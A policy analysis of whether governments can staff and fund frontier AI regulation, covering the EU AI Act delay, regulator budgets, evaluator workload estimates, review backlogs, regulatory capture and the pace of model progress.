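Concern about competitiveness has already delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved the main start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, as National Law Review reported in July.

The European Commission presented the change as economic policy. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, calls simplification "a support tool to EU competitiveness". Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the whole package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also gives a practical reason, citing delays in the technical standards and in the choice of national authorities. Without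 the standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant.

The estimated saving from the delay itself is modest. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the yearly cost of compliance and verification at €200–600 million and assumes that missing standards would raise it by 34 percent, so the delay would save €68–204 million a year. The 34 percent comes from a survey in which 40 percent of companies gave no figure, and it matches the answers only if those companies are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives an increase of about 57 percent and a saving of €113–340 million a year.

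Neither figure accounts for the harm the duties would have prevented in the meantime. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's savings estimates one-sided and warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies in Europe. That would help the largest competitors of the European firms the package is meant to support.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on schedule. Those developers had a finished code to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. A legislature that wants to keep a testing duty in force despite objections about competitiveness should have the technical rules ready before the duty begins. Otherwise, opponents can cite the missing rules as a reason for delay, and even supporters have to accept it.

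## What the state must be able to do

Every design for frontier AI rules depends on officials who can do the work it requires, which may include writing standards, testing models, licensing private verifiers, inspecting companies, deciding what happens to a model and defending that decision in court. If the state is not ready, the rules could be delayed, as the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were.

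The table ranks the designs from least to most demanding. The order is a judgement based on how much technical skill officials need and how many decisions a company could challenge.

| Design | Example | Main work for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Published plans and incident reports | SB 53 | Read reports; sue over breaches |
| Compliance audits | SB 315 | Also define a proper audit and act on its findings |
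| Arbitration above a legal minimum | None yet for AI | Write the minimum, appoint arbitrators, enforce awards |
| Industry code with a fallback | EU code of practice | Judge the code, keep replacement rules ready, supervise each developer |
| Licensed verifiers | FRONTIER Act | Write minimum requirements, license and check verifiers, issue emergency orders |
| Government evaluators | SAFE AI Act draft | Write standards, test models inside each company, block dangerous releases |
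| Approval of each model | Jayapal's framework | All of the above tests and standards, plus a reasoned decision on every release |

Some laws ask even less than SB 53. Connecticut's concentrates on internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to Tam.

A state that licenses private verifiers still needs testing expertise of its own, because officials who cannot test a model themselves will struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no independent private market for this work yet, so the government must do it first and hand it over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, because there are only roughly five frontier laboratories, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry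 built from nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers but still leave officials with a lot of work. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would also keep the registry and receive the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates this office in one line of its definitions, with no budget, no special hiring power and very limited fees. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

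### Four existing bodies

The British and European figures in this table are the two governments' own, from 2025.

| Body | Money | Staff | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | About 40 at that budget (estimate) | Voluntary | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125, across all its work | Can demand it | Can demand documents, require a developer to restrict or recall a model, and fine it |
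| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary | None |
| DIGIT (New York) | Charges on the companies it covers | Newly formed | No right to test | Can write rules and require registration; the state can seek penalties |

The EU has legal powers that Britain's testers lack, but only some of the 125 staff in its AI Office supervise models, while others promote AI research and investment. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) can draw on the Binghamton University research centre, which started with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers.

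CAISI's position is the least secure because no statute establishes it, so a later commerce secretary could close it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Obernolte to put it into law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs.

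### How many evaluators would be enough?

A rough answer is possible with invented but plausible assumptions:

- Ten developers each release one major model and two substantial updates a year, which makes 30 releases.
- A full evaluation takes ten people five weeks, or 50 evaluator-weeks.
- An evaluator works 40 weeks a year after leave and training, and spends half of them building new tests.
- Three employees in five are evaluators, and each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads. Developers supply the computing power.

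The 30 releases then need 1,500 evaluator-weeks a year. If each evaluator spends 20 weeks a year on testing, that requires 75 evaluators, a total staff of 125 and a budget of about $31 million.

| Yearly budget | Staff | Evaluators | Releases tested a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 | 24 | About 10 |
| $20 million | 80 | 48 | About 19 |
| $31 million | 125 | 75 | 30 |
| $100 million | 400 | 240 | 96 |

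CAISI's 2026 funding would cover about a third of the releases, and Obernolte's bill would cover about two thirds. His $100 million would fall short of the $125 million needed if every monthly update counted as a release. If only the ten major models counted, $10 million would almost be enough.

The 50 evaluator-weeks are the least certain assumption. Retraining a copy of each model to look for hidden abilities could double the work and the budget. Paying staff $500,000 each to compete with the laboratories would double the budget again. The estimate also excludes inspections, licensing and lawsuits. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, so a larger budget alone might not be enough.

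### When the tester falls behind

Several proposals let a developer release its model if the government misses its review deadline. The newest is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would get 30 days to review each covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the review ran past its limit. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

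The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but it has other work. Suppose it assigned 24 evaluators to these reviews, and they spent half their time building tests. The remaining time would be enough to staff one ten-person team, which would finish a review every 35 days. With 30 releases a year, a new model would arrive about every 12 days. The table assumes that the agency always gets its extension and reviews models in the order they arrive.

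| Model | Arrives | Time limit ends | Review ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 35 | Reviewed in time |
| B | Day 12 | Day 72 | Day 70 | Reviewed in time |
| C | Day 24 | Day 84 | Day 105 | Can go on sale first |
| D | Day 36 | Day 96 | Day 140 | Can go on sale first |

Every later model waits longer still, so the agency would finish none of those reviews in time to protect people before release, even though it kept working hard. If it abandoned reviews it could not finish in time and started with the models that looked most dangerous, it could again complete about ten a year in time. A statute should allow this. It should also require developers to fix dangers the agency finds late, on day 105 for example, just as if it had found them on day 35.

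The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar sets the opposite default. It would pause the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget. But a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do so by withholding money, and each party seems unlikely to trust the other with that power.

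### Capture

An AI regulator needs the companies' staff, information and help with standards, and that dependence can lead to capture. Staff already move between government and the companies. Besides the member who joined Anthropic, Ziosi and colleagues list an adviser, Dean Ball, who has since moved to OpenAI. Standards are the larger worry. Under OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it measures. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this a choice made for speed, since the government could acquire the access, methods and talent itself. It warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved.

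Aviation is a relevant case because Anthropic has proposed an AI testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing played down a new flight-control system, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had influenced the agency's oversight. FAA managers had at times overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

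A more recent dispute concerns the Commerce Department, which most American bills would put in charge. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times investigation described by Lau and colleagues. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November. The transfer may have been innocent, so this is much weaker evidence than the Boeing case.

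### Political misuse

Officials can also use a legitimate power to reward friends and punish critics. In 1971 a White House tape recorded President Nixon discussing antitrust suits against the television networks with his aide Charles Colson. Nixon preferred to keep the suits as a threat if that would improve his coverage more than suing. The Justice Department sued the following year. A safety power would work just as well for this purpose, since a developer waiting to release a model has a lot to lose if an official delays it.

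Anthropic's case shows why suspicion arises even without proof. The company clashed with the Pentagon after questioning how the military used its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). CNA reports that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the unexplained June directive. The ban and the directive may be unrelated.

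### Safeguards and their weak points

Funding the regulator through a levy protects it from a Congress or president who wants to cut its funding. Split among ten developers, $31 million is about $3 million each. But the regulator then depends on the companies' money, which is risky, as American banking shows. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal regulators, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. An AI levy should be compulsory, at a rate set by statute, and no developer should be able to choose its regulator.

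Published reasons make it easier to detect when officials unfairly favour or punish a company. The FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order to state its basis and be sent to Congress. It has no similar rule for decisions not to act on a model. Officials should have to explain those decisions too when a verifier has referred the model to them.

Fixed terms help less in the United States than elsewhere. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and the post would have no fixed term. Job protection for the technical staff who write the findings would probably help more than a fixed term.

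Courts are the best check on misuse but do little about regulatory capture, since nobody sues over an order that officials never issued. A second regulator can act when the first does not. State attorneys general could enforce the FRONTIER Act alongside the federal government, and the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. But having more regulators also means that more officials can punish a company. A sensible compromise is to let several bodies demand documents and sue, but let only one order a model stopped, with a judge quickly reviewing the order.

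### The speed of law and the speed of models

*Time Horizon 1.1*, by the research organisation METR (2026), measured AI progress by the length of software task that the best models complete with 50 percent success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It found in January that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter measure that requires 80 percent success. The table applies both rates to the wait between a law's enactment and its main duties or rules.

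| Law or bill | Wait | Growth at 4.2 months | Growth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (enacted) | About 3 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 90 days | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 180 days | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| RAISE Act (enacted) | About 12 months | 7 times | 17 times |
| SB 315 audits (enacted) | About 18 months | 20 times | 70 times |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act (draft) | 18 months | 20 times | 70 times |

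If the best models can do an eight-hour task when Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, then at the slower rate they would be able to do about four weeks of work by the time government evaluators arrive. These are extrapolations, and the trend could slow. METR considers its current tests unreliable above 16 hours, and a model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous.

A law that takes effect quickly can still be hard to update. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department begin testing within 90 days, but changing the definition of a covered system would take a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update. Letting an agency define the terms later risks delay. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, the Institute for Security and Technology notes.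 The institute also warns Congress against displacing state laws before the federal rules work, which would leave neither in force. The SAFE draft avoids this gap by letting state laws continue during the 18 months.

Parts of that draft could start much sooner. Reporting a theft, securing model weights and giving officials access don't depend on the latest test, so they could begin within weeks. Evaluators could start at the largest laboratories and add others as the staff grew. Hiring would take most of the time. To get from 40 people to 125 in 18 months, CAISI would have to add about five a month and replace everyone who left for a laboratory.
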